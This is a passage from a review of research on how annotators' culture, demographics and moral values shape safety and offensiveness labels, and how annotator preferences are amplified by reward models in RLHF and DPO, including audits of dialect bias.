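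The annotators rated 4,554 English comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Each person rated 40, and at least three people from every region rated each comment. Earlier annotators had disagreed about half the comments, and another 40% mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, so the regions would probably differ less on ordinary comments.

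A companion paper on the same annotators, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), reports substantial differences between cultures in what people find offensive.

Such differences can matter for a dataset even if people vary far more within countries than between them, because averaging does not remove a tendency that all the annotators share. In an invented example, differences between individuals account for 40% of the variation in ratings and country for 4%. If a project hires n annotators from one country, individual differences contribute 40/n to the variance of the panel's average strictness, while country contributes 4 whatever the panel's size. The two contributions are equal at n = 10, and country contributes more in larger panels.

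The example concerns only how strict people are overall, but two regions could be equally strict and still object to different comments. One comment blamed feminism for transgender athletes and students. Most annotators in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania called it offensive, and most in the other four regions did not. North America and Western Europe disagreed, so the split was not between the West and everyone else. However, this was one of the most divisive of 4,554 comments, and with as few as three votes per region, some splits like this would arise by chance.

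After labelling, the annotators answered a 36-item questionnaire about six moral values: care, equality, proportionality, authority, loyalty and purity. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* identifies care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding physical and spiritual contamination) as mediators, meaning that how much people value them differs by region and is linked to their ratings. If so, a project can measure these cultural differences in each annotator instead of guessing them from nationality.

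Grouping annotators by moral values does not always produce more cohesive groups than grouping them by region. Davani and colleagues sorted annotators into six groups by their moral values. For each moral group and each region, they divided the agreement among members by the members' agreement with outsiders, so a ratio below 1 means that members agreed more with outsiders than with one another. The ratio ranged from 0.75 to 1.46 for the moral groups and from 1.00 to 1.36 for the regions.

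### Volunteers from 87 countries

In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) examined whose judgements existing datasets match. They took 300 everyday situations from Social Chemistry, a dataset about what is socially acceptable, and 300 statements from Dynahate, a hate speech dataset. Volunteers relabelled them on LabintheWild, a website where people join experiments to learn about themselves. The 1,096 participants came from 87 countries and gave 16,299 labels.

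For each group of volunteers, the researchers averaged the labels on each item, then calculated the correlation between those averages and the dataset's own labels. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly. The table shows the correlations for some of the groups, based on where people had lived longest.

| Group | Social Chemistry: correlation (number of labels) | Dynahate: correlation (number of labels) |
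|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 0.76 (8,289) | 0.70 (4,025) |
| Confucian countries | 0.75 (528) | 0.47 (154) |
| Baltic countries | 0.73 (140) | 0.38 (54) |
| Protestant Europe | 0.65 (706) | 0.40 (387) |
| African and Islamic countries | 0.54 (316) | 0.39 (234) |
| Latin America | 0.45 (281) | 0.39 (65) |

The labels in both datasets, Social Chemistry and Dynahate, also matched the judgements of volunteers who were white, college-educated or in their twenties better than those of other ethnic groups, education levels or large age groups. Social Chemistry's annotators were largely American and Dynahate's were mostly British, so Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets reflect the people who label them.

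The label counts undermine much of this ranking. An average over many people contains less noise than one person's answer, so it correlates better with almost anything. If one annotator's labels have a correlation of r with the dataset, and any two annotators in the group have a correlation of ρ with each other, the average of n annotators has a correlation of

r × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

On Dynahate, people from English-speaking countries gave about 13 labels per item, and their agreement statistic suggests a ρ of about 0.40. Averaging that many labels would then raise the correlation by a factor of about 1.5, so a single annotator from these countries would have a correlation of about 0.47 instead of 0.70. Most of the other groups gave roughly one label per item or fewer, so their figures need little correction. After correction, the English-speaking countries' lead shrinks from about 0.3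 to about 0.1.

On Social Chemistry, the same correction lowers the correlation for English-speaking countries from 0.76 to about 0.55, below several other groups. The calculation is rough, but it means the published correlations are not enough to show that Social Chemistry fits English-speaking countries best. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), a joint re-analysis of several datasets, found that grouping countries by culture did not significantly improve predictions of the labels in NLPositionality or CREHate.

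Using volunteers may also make countries look more alike than they are. Someone in Cairo who chooses to spend an evening comparing their moral judgements with an AI system's, in English and for no pay, may have more in common with a volunteer in Seattle than with their neighbours.

### Explanations other than culture

Weak English could also explain the differences, and Liu and colleagues' data partly support this. If non-native speakers miss insults, they should be less likely to flag comments that most annotators flagged. Native and non-native speakers did differ significantly on such comments when judging personal attacks and aggression. When judging toxicity, however, they differed significantly only on comments that most annotators had judged harmless, which suggests that native speakers were more willing to flag doubtful cases.

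Davani and colleagues accepted only people who said they read and wrote English well. Annotators in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose "I do not understand this message" for 6% of comments, more often than those in the other five regions (2% to 4%). If poor comprehension caused the regional differences in labelling, annotators in the other five regions would be expected to choose it more often. However, people can misread a comment without noticing, and some may be reluctant to admit confusion after saying they know English well.

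Annotators can also know the language perfectly and still miss a reference. Joshi's linguists had more than 8,000 hours of experience annotating English, and they still had to look up American news stories. South Africans rarely answered "I don't know" about South African posts, while Australians gave that answer for one in seven of them. Researchers could test whether missing knowledge contributes to the differences between countries by giving half the annotators in each country a short note explaining unfamiliar names and slang. If labels differed less between countries among the annotators who got the note, missing knowledge was part of the cause.

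Differences in how people use the rating scale are harder to rule out. Two people who are equally offended by a comment can rate it 3 and 4 because one of them avoids strong answers. If that habit is more common in some countries, average ratings will differ even if people react the same way. Scale use could also produce the link with moral values, because the moral questionnaire used numerical agreement ratings too. Someone who tends to choose high numbers would seem to hold moral values more strongly and to be more easily offended. One of the six moral groups consists of people who agreed strongly with statements about all six values, and most of them came from the Indian cultural sphere, sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab countries. They may hold all those values strongly or just tend to agree with statements. Comparing how each region ranks the same comments, instead of its average scores,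 would remove much of this problem.

In CREHate, the annotators' country is confounded with the platform used to recruit them. Lee and colleagues hired Australians, Britons and South Africans through Prolific, Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Singaporeans through Tictag. The American annotators were all "Masters", a status for highly experienced workers. Only 3% of the Americans were in their twenties, compared with 60% of the Singaporeans and 73% of the South Africans.

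These differences cannot explain everything, because the British and American panels agreed more than random groups did, even though they used different platforms and had different age profiles. But every Singaporean label came from Tictag, so CREHate cannot show whether Singapore's labels differ because of its culture or because of who works for that service.

The irony corpus avoids this confusion because all its annotators came from Prolific. Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues found in *EPIC* that Indian annotators agreed with the majority label less than Irish ones did (average kappas of 0.41 and 0.50), though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062). Casola and colleagues calculated that dividing the English-language annotators by nationality produced only 4.1% more polarisation than dividing them at random, compared with 12.4% for gender, 16.9% for generation and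 21.5% for ethnicity. Country may matter less for irony than for hate speech, but the result is a reason to suspect that some of the gaps in CREHate come from recruitment.

Pay could also affect the labels. Lee and colleagues paid at least £9 an hour everywhere, which buys much more in Johannesburg than in London and may attract a different kind of worker. Davani and colleagues paid above the going rate in each country. Neither study varied pay within a country, so the effect of pay on the labels is unknown.

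## Eight safety datasets compared by the annotators' culture

Two countries' labels can differ because of the annotators' age and gender as well as their culture. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) therefore tests whether an annotator's culture still predicts safety labels, such as "offensive" or "harmful", after adjusting for age, gender and ethnicity.

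The comparison covers datasets that record both the annotators' demographics and some sign of where they came from. Only eight of 1,062 candidate records qualified. They include D3CODE (shortened to D3), CREHate and the hate speech half of NLPositionality. DICES-990 and PRISM contain judgements of conversations with chatbots, and Severity records how upsetting people find 66 kinds of harmful content. The last two, DIVE and CulturalFrames, contain judgements of AI-generated images, so they are only indirect evidence about text.

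None of the original studies balanced its annotators by culture, age, gender and ethnicity together, or adjusted for all the standard demographics at once.

### Cultural zones

The World Values Survey collects views on religion, family, politics and trust from people in many countries. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found that two dimensions account for over 70% of the variation between countries' answers. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and gender equality.

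Inglehart and Welzel plot countries on these two axes and divide the resulting map into cultural zones. Countries in a zone share values and some history or religion, but they need not be neighbours. The Philippines, for instance, is in the Latin America zone.

Where possible, Saakyan and colleagues assigned each annotator to a zone by country of longest residence or birth. A recent immigrant may not have absorbed the values of the new country, and people with two nationalities may report whichever gets them better-paid work. In DIVE, whose annotators lived in Britain or the US, zones based on country of birth improved predictions of the ratings (p = 0.003), but zones based on nationality did not (p = 0.344).

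### The multilevel model

The basic model splits each rating into four parts:

rating = average + annotator effect + item effect + error

H_ij = β₀ + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

Here H_ij is annotator i's rating of item j. Suppose the average rating is 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 4. A strict annotator might add 0.5 to every rating, a nasty comment might add 1.2 whoever reads it, and the remaining error might be −0.2. The rating is then 1.0 + 0.5 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 2.5. Because the model estimates strictness and nastiness together, an annotator does not look strict just because they happened to receive nasty comments. For yes-or-no labels, the same sum without the error term predicts the log of the odds of a "yes".

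The next step is to add group terms:

H_ij = β₀ + age + gender + ethnicity + cultural zone + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

Each group term adds a fixed amount to the ratings of everyone in that group. The annotator effect u_i then covers only the differences between annotators that the group terms don't explain.

Adding terms to a model never worsens its best fit, since the extra terms can be set to zero. A likelihood ratio test checks whether the improvement is larger than useless terms would produce by chance. It uses the log-likelihood, which is higher when the model makes the observed labels more probable. For CREHate, the log-likelihood was −19,501.37 with demographics alone and −19,497.81 with cultural zone added. The test statistic is twice the difference, or 7.12. One useless extra term would produce an improvement at least that large less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008).

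Because a statistically significant effect can be small, Saakyan and colleagues also report how much adding culture reduces the annotator variance, which measures how much annotator effects differ from person to person. In D3, the variance was 0.43 with demographics alone and 0.41 with cultural zone added, a fall of 4.8% when calculated from the unrounded values. Adding cultural zone therefore left unexplained about 95% of the variance in strictness that demographics had not explained.

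### What culture added to demographics

Culture significantly improved the fit in six of the eight datasets. The p-values compare demographics plus cultural zone with demographics alone.

| Dataset | p-value | Change in annotator variance | Adjusted for ethnicity | Same items across cultures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | <0.001 | −18.5% | No | No |
| DICES-990 | 0.005 | −6.5% | Yes | Yes |
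| D3 | <0.001 | −4.8% | No | Yes |
| Severity | <0.001 | −3.2% | Yes | Yes |
| NLPositionality | 0.271 | −2.1% | Yes | Yes |
| CREHate | 0.008 | −1.1% | Yes | Yes |
| PRISM | 0.012 | −1.1% | Yes | No |
| DIVE | 0.581 | +0.3% | Yes | Yes |

The average reduction in annotator variance is 4.6%, but CulturalFrames accounts for half of that, and without it the average is 2.7%. CulturalFrames is also the weakest test because annotators from each culture judged a different set of images, so a difference between cultures could be a difference between images.

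PRISM has a similar problem, because each person rated their own conversations. Its result also depends on how the countries are grouped. When Saakyan and colleagues replaced the zones with four larger groups, culture had no significant effect in PRISM (p = 0.942), while the other five positive results remained significant.

NLPositionality is easy to explain as an exception: 97% of its annotators belonged to one zone, which left almost nobody to compare them with.

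In DIVE, culture predicted the ratings on its own, but the effect disappeared once the model included demographics. Saakyan and colleagues give no reason, but their estimates suggest that ethnicity explains the change. Annotators born in the African-Islamic zone gave harm ratings 0.33 points higher than those born in English-speaking countries, and the gap shrank to 0.18 after adjusting for demographics. Ethnicity and country of birth overlap, and for people now living in Britain or the US, ethnicity seems to provide most of the predictive information.

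This also matters for the positive results, because D3 and CulturalFrames did not record ethnicity. Only five datasets both recorded ethnicity and had people from different cultures judge the same items. Culture added something in three of those five.

CREHate shows the opposite pattern from DIVE. Cultural zone alone did not predict its labels (p = 0.203), but it did after adjustment for demographics. The first result is partly due to how the zones are drawn, since they group Singapore with South Africa, the two countries that agreed with each other least. With the four larger groups, which separate these countries, culture predicted the labels even without the adjustment (p = 0.002).

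None of these models adjusts for how people were recruited. DICES-990 has annotators from only two countries, India and the US, so its "culture" effect includes every other difference between those two groups of workers.

In D3, after adjustment for age and gender, annotators in the African-Islamic zone rated comments an estimated 0.30 points more offensive than annotators in English-speaking countries did, on a scale from 0 to 4. The standard deviation among individual annotators was about 0.64. If strictness follows a bell curve, a random annotator from the African-Islamic zone would be stricter than a random one from an English-speaking country about 63% of the time. The difference is large enough to shift a dataset's labels but too small to predict an individual's ratings well.

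D3 was also the only dataset in which the effect of demographics varied by culture. Women in English-speaking countries rated comments 0.26 points more offensive than men did, while women in the Confucian zone rated them 0.28 points less offensive. A single gender adjustment across all regions averages out these opposite effects. Such patterns may have gone undetected in the other datasets, since only D3 balanced age and gender within each region.

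### Items that only one group would call unsafe

The multilevel model adds the same amount to every rating from a zone, so it can only detect that one culture is stricter overall. Saakyan and colleagues also looked for individual items that only one culture objects to. They divided the values map into four quadrants: secular with self-expression, secular with survival, traditional with survival, and traditional with self-expression. They call an item culturally sensitive if exactly one of these groups of countries would probably judge it unsafe.

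The procedure for each item is as follows:

1. Count the votes in each group. Any rating above "completely safe" counts as unsafe, except in Severity, where the bar is higher.
2. Drop groups with fewer than three votes. Where the data allow it, also drop groups whose voters are all of one gender, age group or ethnicity.
3. For each remaining group, estimate the probability H that a majority of such people would call the item unsafe. The estimate starts by treating every possible share of "unsafe" votes as equally likely, then updates on the votes. With k unsafe votes out of n, the share follows a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, and H is the part of it above one half.
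4. Multiply one group's H by (1 − H) for each of the others. The result, S, is the probability that this group alone would call the item unsafe.
5. Call the item culturally sensitive if S is above 0.5 for exactly one group.

One of their examples is a D3 comment that begins "Disgusting!" and asks how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church will take "to wise up". All five annotators from traditional, self-expression countries called it offensive, but none of the eight from secular, self-expression countries did. H is 1 − 0.5⁶, or 0.984, for the first group and 0.5⁹, or 0.002, for the second. For these groups, S is 0.984 × 0.998, or 0.98, so the comment easily qualifies.

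Most items that qualify are much less clear. If three of five annotators in one group flag a post and one of five in another group does, S is 0.58. That is above a threshold of 0.5 but below one of 0.7, and the overall rate falls sharply between those two thresholds.

| Dataset | S above 0.5 | S above 0.7 | S above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 13.9% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| DICES-990 | 13.1% | 7.5% | 1.3% |
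| CREHate | 11.1% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| D3 | 10.9% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Severity | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0% |

With NLPositionality, where only nine items had enough votes, the average falls from 10.5% to 3.4% to 0.4%. CulturalFrames is missing because its annotator groups judged different images.

Some of these items would qualify by chance. Suppose two groups of five annotators have identical views, and each person has a 20% chance of flagging a post. About 9% of such posts would still count as culturally sensitive under the rule, and about 30% would if each person had a 50% chance. Saakyan and colleagues' estimate has no baseline for this, although they could have made one by shuffling the annotators among the groups and counting again. The 10% figure therefore probably overestimates real cultural disagreement, at least where each group has only a handful of votes. Chance has less effect on DICES-990,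 which has about 52 annotators per conversation and still has the highest rate under the stricter threshold.

The paper's conclusion describes the figure as 10% of unsafe items, but it is 10% of all items with enough votes, including safe ones, so the share of unsafe items would be higher. In DICES-990, annotators from only one of the two countries flagged roughly half the conversations that either country's annotators would probably call unsafe.

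A typical project would not miss all of these items, because many projects recruit mainly in secular, self-expression countries such as the US and Britain, and some items were flagged only by that group. Without those items, the share is between 8% and 11% in the four larger datasets. The definition also excludes posts that two or three of the other groups found unsafe, which such a project would miss too.

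### Groups and individuals

Many researchers object that country is the wrong thing to measure. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* attributes 39.5% of the variance in the D3 annotators' ratings to individual differences, 2.9% to country and 0.7% to region. Country and region together account for about a twelfth of the variance between people. Assuming that someone matches their country's average therefore stereotypes them and is usually wrong.

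The same study split each person's score for the moral value of care into their country's average and their own distance from it. Someone one point above their country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive (p < 0.001). The country average had a larger coefficient, 0.27, but it was not significant (p = 0.087), and with only 21 countries the estimate is imprecise. For purity, both coefficients were 0.05, and only the individual one was significant. These results show that personal values matter, but they don't rule out an effect of national averages.

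*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) makes a stronger case for the individual. It analysed four datasets with multilevel models that included hundreds of features of the texts, the annotators' traits, and combinations of the two. For D3, it split the annotators randomly into halves and analysed each separately. Care was the only trait that predicted ratings by itself in both halves. Country appeared only in combinations, such as being from Egypt together with age or social status. In two of the other datasets, on hate speech and offensiveness, no annotator trait had a clear effect by itself.

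Their method shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero, so it is good at finding the few strongest predictors but bad at ruling out weak ones. The analysis also included region and moral values, which overlap with country and could account for some of its effect. Davani and colleagues found, for example, that the annotators who agreed least with most of the moral statements came mainly from Western Europe, Oceania and the Sinosphere.

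Other recent studies are split. Most of them concern groups within a country, so they bear on the general dispute more than on nationality:

- *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, warns against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring what a person thinks from the average of their group. It also reports that demographics don't consistently explain labels on less social tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar.
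- *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found generally weak links between demographics and labels on posts about US elections. The strongest was between ideology and labelling a post as speculation (0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1).
- *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that ethnicity and gender consistently helped explain why annotators split into opposing camps over toxic posts, even when few annotators came from a group.

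A fourth study, *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), shows how both sides can be right. It attributes 92% of the variance in sexism labels to the tweets, leaving 8% for demographics and everything else. Yet the odds that a Black annotator would label a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a white annotator. If a white annotator had a 20% chance of calling a tweet sexist, a Black annotator would have a 58% chance. A small share of the variance can include a large difference between two groups, particularly if one group is a small part of the sample.

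Saakyan and colleagues accept that moral values and individual labelling habits predict labels better than broad demographics do, but reply that this information is expensive and hard to collect at scale, whereas country is a cheap stand-in. They also acknowledge that their results could encourage stereotyping, that the values map may stigmatise developing countries, and that their four groups combine countries as different as Japan and Russia (the Confucian and Orthodox zones).

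The reply is convincing for recruitment but less so for analysis. A project can choose to hire in Egypt, but it can't easily find people with a high score for care before hiring them. Once they are hired, though, a moral questionnaire like D3's costs little. Country accounts for only a small share of the variance, but that still doesn't justify recruiting from one place, because averaging a panel's answers removes individual differences but not a tendency the whole panel shares.

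### Language models as stand-ins for annotators

If a language model could predict how each group would vote, a project could avoid recruiting annotators in dozens of countries. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether models can do this on 7,119 items from D3, CREHate and DICES-990. They trained two small models, DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B, on part of the data. They gave two others, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, a description of each group's values and asked them to answer as its members would.

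They scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unsafe items a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, and compared them with a rule that labels everything unsafe. All four models beat the rule on CREHate and DICES-990 but not consistently on D3, the only one of the three datasets with all four groups. The models matched the rule or did worse for the secular, survival group and the traditional, self-expression group.

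D3 is a harder test partly because calling everything unsafe earns a higher F1 when unsafe items are common. American annotators judged only about 13% of the DICES-990 conversations unsafe, so this rule scores about 0.22 there. In D3, the secular, self-expression group judged about 48% of comments unsafe, and the same rule scores 0.65. Correct answers based on three or four votes are also uncertain, which limits how well any model could do. All four models are small, and the two prompted ones were set to low reasoning effort, so a larger model might do better. The results still don't support replacing annotators with models like these.

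A second experiment tried only to find the culturally sensitive items, so that a project could send them to a more varied panel. On a test set that was half sensitive items and half items every group called safe, Gemma scored 0.72 and DeBERTa 0.71, compared with 0.67 for calling every item sensitive. Only Gemma's lead over that baseline was statistically significant (p = 0.044), and neither model's training on D3 carried over to the other two datasets. In a real collection, where perhaps one item in ten is sensitive, a much larger share of the items flagged as sensitive would be false alarms.

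### Whom to recruit

Saakyan and colleagues advise projects to balance annotators by cultural quadrant as well as by age, gender and ethnicity. In the eight datasets, the least represented groups were annotators from countries with secular and survival values and those from countries with traditional and self-expression values. If annotators haven't described their own culture or answered a values survey, the paper recommends using the country where they have lived longest or were born. It also recommends analyzing the data with multilevel models and, if money is short, using a trained classifier to select which items go to the wider panel of annotators.

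The advice on recruitment and analysis is sound even if the true rate of sensitive items is nearer 3% than 10%. The classifier needs more testing before projects use it, since a project would have to collect labels from several cultures to train it and might gain little over choosing items at random. A project with a limited budget may do better to have a varied panel, with at least ten people per group, label a random sample of the data. That would show how often the groups disagree in that dataset before the project pays to label the rest.

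Recruiting varied annotators also doesn't settle what to do when the groups disagree. Saakyan and colleagues warn against always siding with whichever group calls an item unsafe, because a model trained that way may refuse harmless requests or censor legitimate speech. They suggest adjusting the model to the place where people will use it. A filter might then flag the comment about the Catholic Church in one country and leave it up in another.

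## How annotators' preferences become a reward model

A filter trained on offensiveness labels learns to reproduce them. If annotators flag 60% of posts of a certain kind, a well-trained filter gives each such post about a 60% chance of being offensive. Preference labels affect a chat model less directly. Developers turn them into scores and then train the model to earn high scores, so a mild preference among annotators can become something the model does almost every time.

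Developers call the standard method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because the chat model learns by trial and error which answers score highly.

### From choices to scores

A reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, the reward r, for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things that people have compared in pairs, links these rewards to the annotators' choices:

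P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward gap. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every answer's reward would not change these probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

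Suppose annotators compare answers that differ only in phrasing, such as the American "write me on the weekend" and the British "write to me at the weekend". If they choose the American version 60 times out of 100, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Under the formula, the reward gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so the reward for the American phrasing is higher by ln(1.5), or about 0.41.

### From scores to habits

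The chat model then trains to maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages, over the answers the new model gives, the logarithm of how much more likely each has become. The penalty keeps the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, and its weight, β, sets how strictly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the ideal solution:

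new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(r/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It disappears when one answer's probability is divided by another's, which leaves

new odds = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

With a gap of 0.41 and a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the American phrasing by about 58. A model that used each phrasing half the time would end up using the American one 98% of the time.

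Raising the annotators' odds to the power 1/β is a shortcut, since 1.5¹⁰ is also about 58. The table shows how often the ideal model would use the American phrasing if it started at 50%.

| Annotators who choose it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 99.97% |

A weight of 0.05 is realistic, since Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it to train chat models in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*.

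The model comes to favor a phrasing more strongly than annotators did because it is trained to score highly, not to match how often they chose each phrasing. If American phrasing scores slightly higher on every prompt, the model does best by using it nearly always, and only the penalty discourages this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review, explains that without the penalty, the ideal model gives only the top-scoring answer and minority preferences have no influence.

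*Verbalized Sampling* reports that annotators systematically favour familiar text, and that this plays a central part in the loss of variety after training. Adding more annotators would not remove this preference, because they all seem to share it. What sounds familiar depends partly on where someone grew up, so annotators from a single country could favour that country's phrasing without thinking about nationality.

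The Bradley-Terry model also can't distinguish a mild preference that everyone shares from a strong disagreement between groups. If 60% of annotators are American and always choose American phrasing, while the other 40% are British and always choose British phrasing, the labels again split 60 to 40 and the reward gap is again 0.41. The ideal model then uses American phrasing 98% of the time with everybody.

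Majority voting makes this worse. If five randomly chosen annotators vote on each pair, American phrasing wins about 68% of pairs instead of 60%. Training on the results would multiply the odds of American phrasing by about 2,100 instead of 58.

### What the calculation leaves out

The figure of 58 is what perfect training on a perfect reward model would eventually produce. Developers often stop training well before that point. Annotators also rarely see two answers that differ only in phrasing, so the reward model has to infer the value of phrasing from pairs that also differ in length, accuracy and tone. It might miss a small preference, or overrate American phrasing because it happened to appear in answers that were better for other reasons.

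If a dataset has only one label per comparison, a large reward model that memorised its training pairs would fit each choice as if annotators were unanimous, even where they would split 60-40, and could exaggerate the gap between the two answers' rewards. The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues used can also widen or narrow a gap of 0.41 before the penalty applies, because it rescales the rewards within each group of sampled answers.

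The result also depends on how often the model used American phrasing to begin with. A model that used it only 1% of the time would reach 37% after its odds rose 58-fold, still below the annotators' 60%. Most models probably start well above 1% for American English, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that whether the ideal model is less varied than human answers depends on the rewards, the starting model and the human answers used for comparison.

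### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. Since the ideal chat model follows from the rewards, the formula can be turned around to recover the rewards from the chat model:

r_A − r_B = β × ln(new odds of A over B / old odds of A over B)

DPO replaces the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula with this expression, then adjusts the chat model's own probabilities to fit the annotators' choices. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method as a way to train on preferences with a simple loss function and no reinforcement learning. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares it to ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers.

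DPO produces the same amplification. To fit a 60-40 split, β times the logarithm of the change in odds must equal 0.41, so with β at 0.1 the odds again rise about 58-fold. Reward models are also still used with DPO. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the versions now more common in practice, the partly trained model writes new answers and a separate reward or preference model labels them.

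### Reward models and African American Language

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed audit of dialect in reward models. It compares White Mainstream English with African American Language, its term for the dialect whose tweets were disproportionately marked as offensive by annotators in Sap and colleagues' datasets. Both dialects are spoken in the United States, so the audit does not directly measure bias by nationality, but the same method would work for Indian or Nigerian English.

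Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models, some of them trained with DPO. They used the 1,843 items in RewardBench, a standard test, that were not about programming. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. They rewrote the prompts and both answers in African American Language using ten grammar rules and ten spelling rules, so that "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

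A reward model gets an item right if it gives the better answer the higher score. All 17 models did worse on the dialect version. Accuracy fell by 4 points on average and by 7 at most, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 models. When the question about the iPhone PIN was in mainstream English, one model scored a refusal higher than an answer that revealed the PIN, but it scored the refusal lower when the question was in dialect.

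Some answers in RewardBench are labeled "better" only because a stronger AI model wrote them, so accuracy here does not purely measure agreement with people. Mire and colleagues also assumed that the better answer stays better after translation.

They then compared the scores directly. The figures below are standardised gaps, where 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.8 as large. Positive numbers mean mainstream English scored higher.

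| Texts compared | Average of 17 models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-translated answers | 0.68 | 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Human-written pairs | −0.07 | −0.65 to 0.34 |
| Replies to prompts in mainstream English | 0.62 | 0.39 to 0.96 |
| Replies to prompts in African American Language | 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.85 |

The last two rows show that the models don't reward replies for matching the user's dialect. Every model scored the mainstream reply higher even when the prompt was in African American Language, and the prompt's dialect made little difference to the size of the gap. A chat model trained on these scores would tend to answer everyone in mainstream English. Some users may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less desirable than one that used standard English.

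The second row, which uses human-written pairs as a check on the machine translations, weakens the audit's main finding. It covers 2,365 pairs, mostly real tweets with versions that people rewrote in mainstream English. Six models scored the mainstream versions significantly higher, nine scored the dialect versions significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference.

The translations could therefore be causing much of the gap. Speakers of the dialect had approved the grammar rules. Students who spoke it rated the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural. In one translated answer, "upload" became "uploat", which a reward model could easily treat as a typo. The human-written pairs are also limited as evidence, because they are tweets, which are unlike a chatbot's answers, and the researchers had to score them without a prompt.

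Both results could also occur if a reward model scores rewritten text lower, whatever its dialect. The dialect version is always the rewritten one in the RewardBench items, while the mainstream version is the rewritten one in most of the human-written pairs. Such a model would favour mainstream English in the machine translations but not in the tweets. Testing this would require pairs in which dialect speakers write original answers to chatbot prompts and other people translate them.

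Newer reward models show a smaller and less consistent gap. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026), a computer scientist at Oxford, gave ten of them reasoning problems in both dialects, each followed by the same correct answer. Eight models scored the two versions significantly differently, but the direction depended on the subject. On average, the models gave higher scores when algorithm problems were in standard English and when logic and planning problems were in the dialect. All the effects were small, at most 0.25 on the standardised scale. Only the question changed dialect, so the results don't contradict Mire and colleagues' findings about replies.

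### National varieties and cultures

Elle also tested single words from five dialects, including Indian and Singaporean English, as answers to "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Words found only in the dialect texts scored higher than words found only in the standard ones. This is weak evidence about nationality, because a reward model could rank these words for reasons unrelated to dialect. The words unique to one set included "lil" and "wanna", and those unique to the other included "Calculate" and "regardless".

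Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, counted how often the American and British forms of 1,813 pairs, such as two spellings of the same word, appeared in training data. American forms made up 81% of the matches in public datasets for preferences, reward modelling and safety. American spellings made up 73% to 87% of the spelling matches in each of the six base-model training datasets the researchers examined.

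These counts measure what the datasets contain, not what annotators chose. If both answers in a pair say "color", the spelling doesn't affect the difference between their rewards, and the annotator's choice is no evidence of a spelling preference. A reward model trained on a dataset that is 81% American therefore might not reward American spelling. To find out whether it does, a researcher would have to take the pairs in which one answer uses American spelling and the other British, and count how often each won.

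*DiaLLM* (2026) describes deliberately training models towards Indian, Australian and British English with a reward for grammatical features listed in an atlas of English varieties. But in a separate linguistic analysis, the method that raised this reward most produced the fewest visible dialect markers in two of the three model families.

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark is the broadest cultural test of reward models. It has 8,576 items covering ten cultures, identified by language. For each item, a reward model must pick the one appropriate answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best system, a large Qwen chat model prompted to judge the answers, scored 76.5%, and the best conventional reward model scored 73.0%. Questions about values, taken from the World Values Survey, were the hardest.

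The models did not always score highest in English. The Qwen model scored 83.4% on the German items and 71.5% on the English ones, while a reward model based on Llama scored 77.5% in English and 64.3% in Vietnamese. The benchmark has one category for English and one for Arabic, so it can't show differences between Britain and the US, or between Egypt and Morocco.

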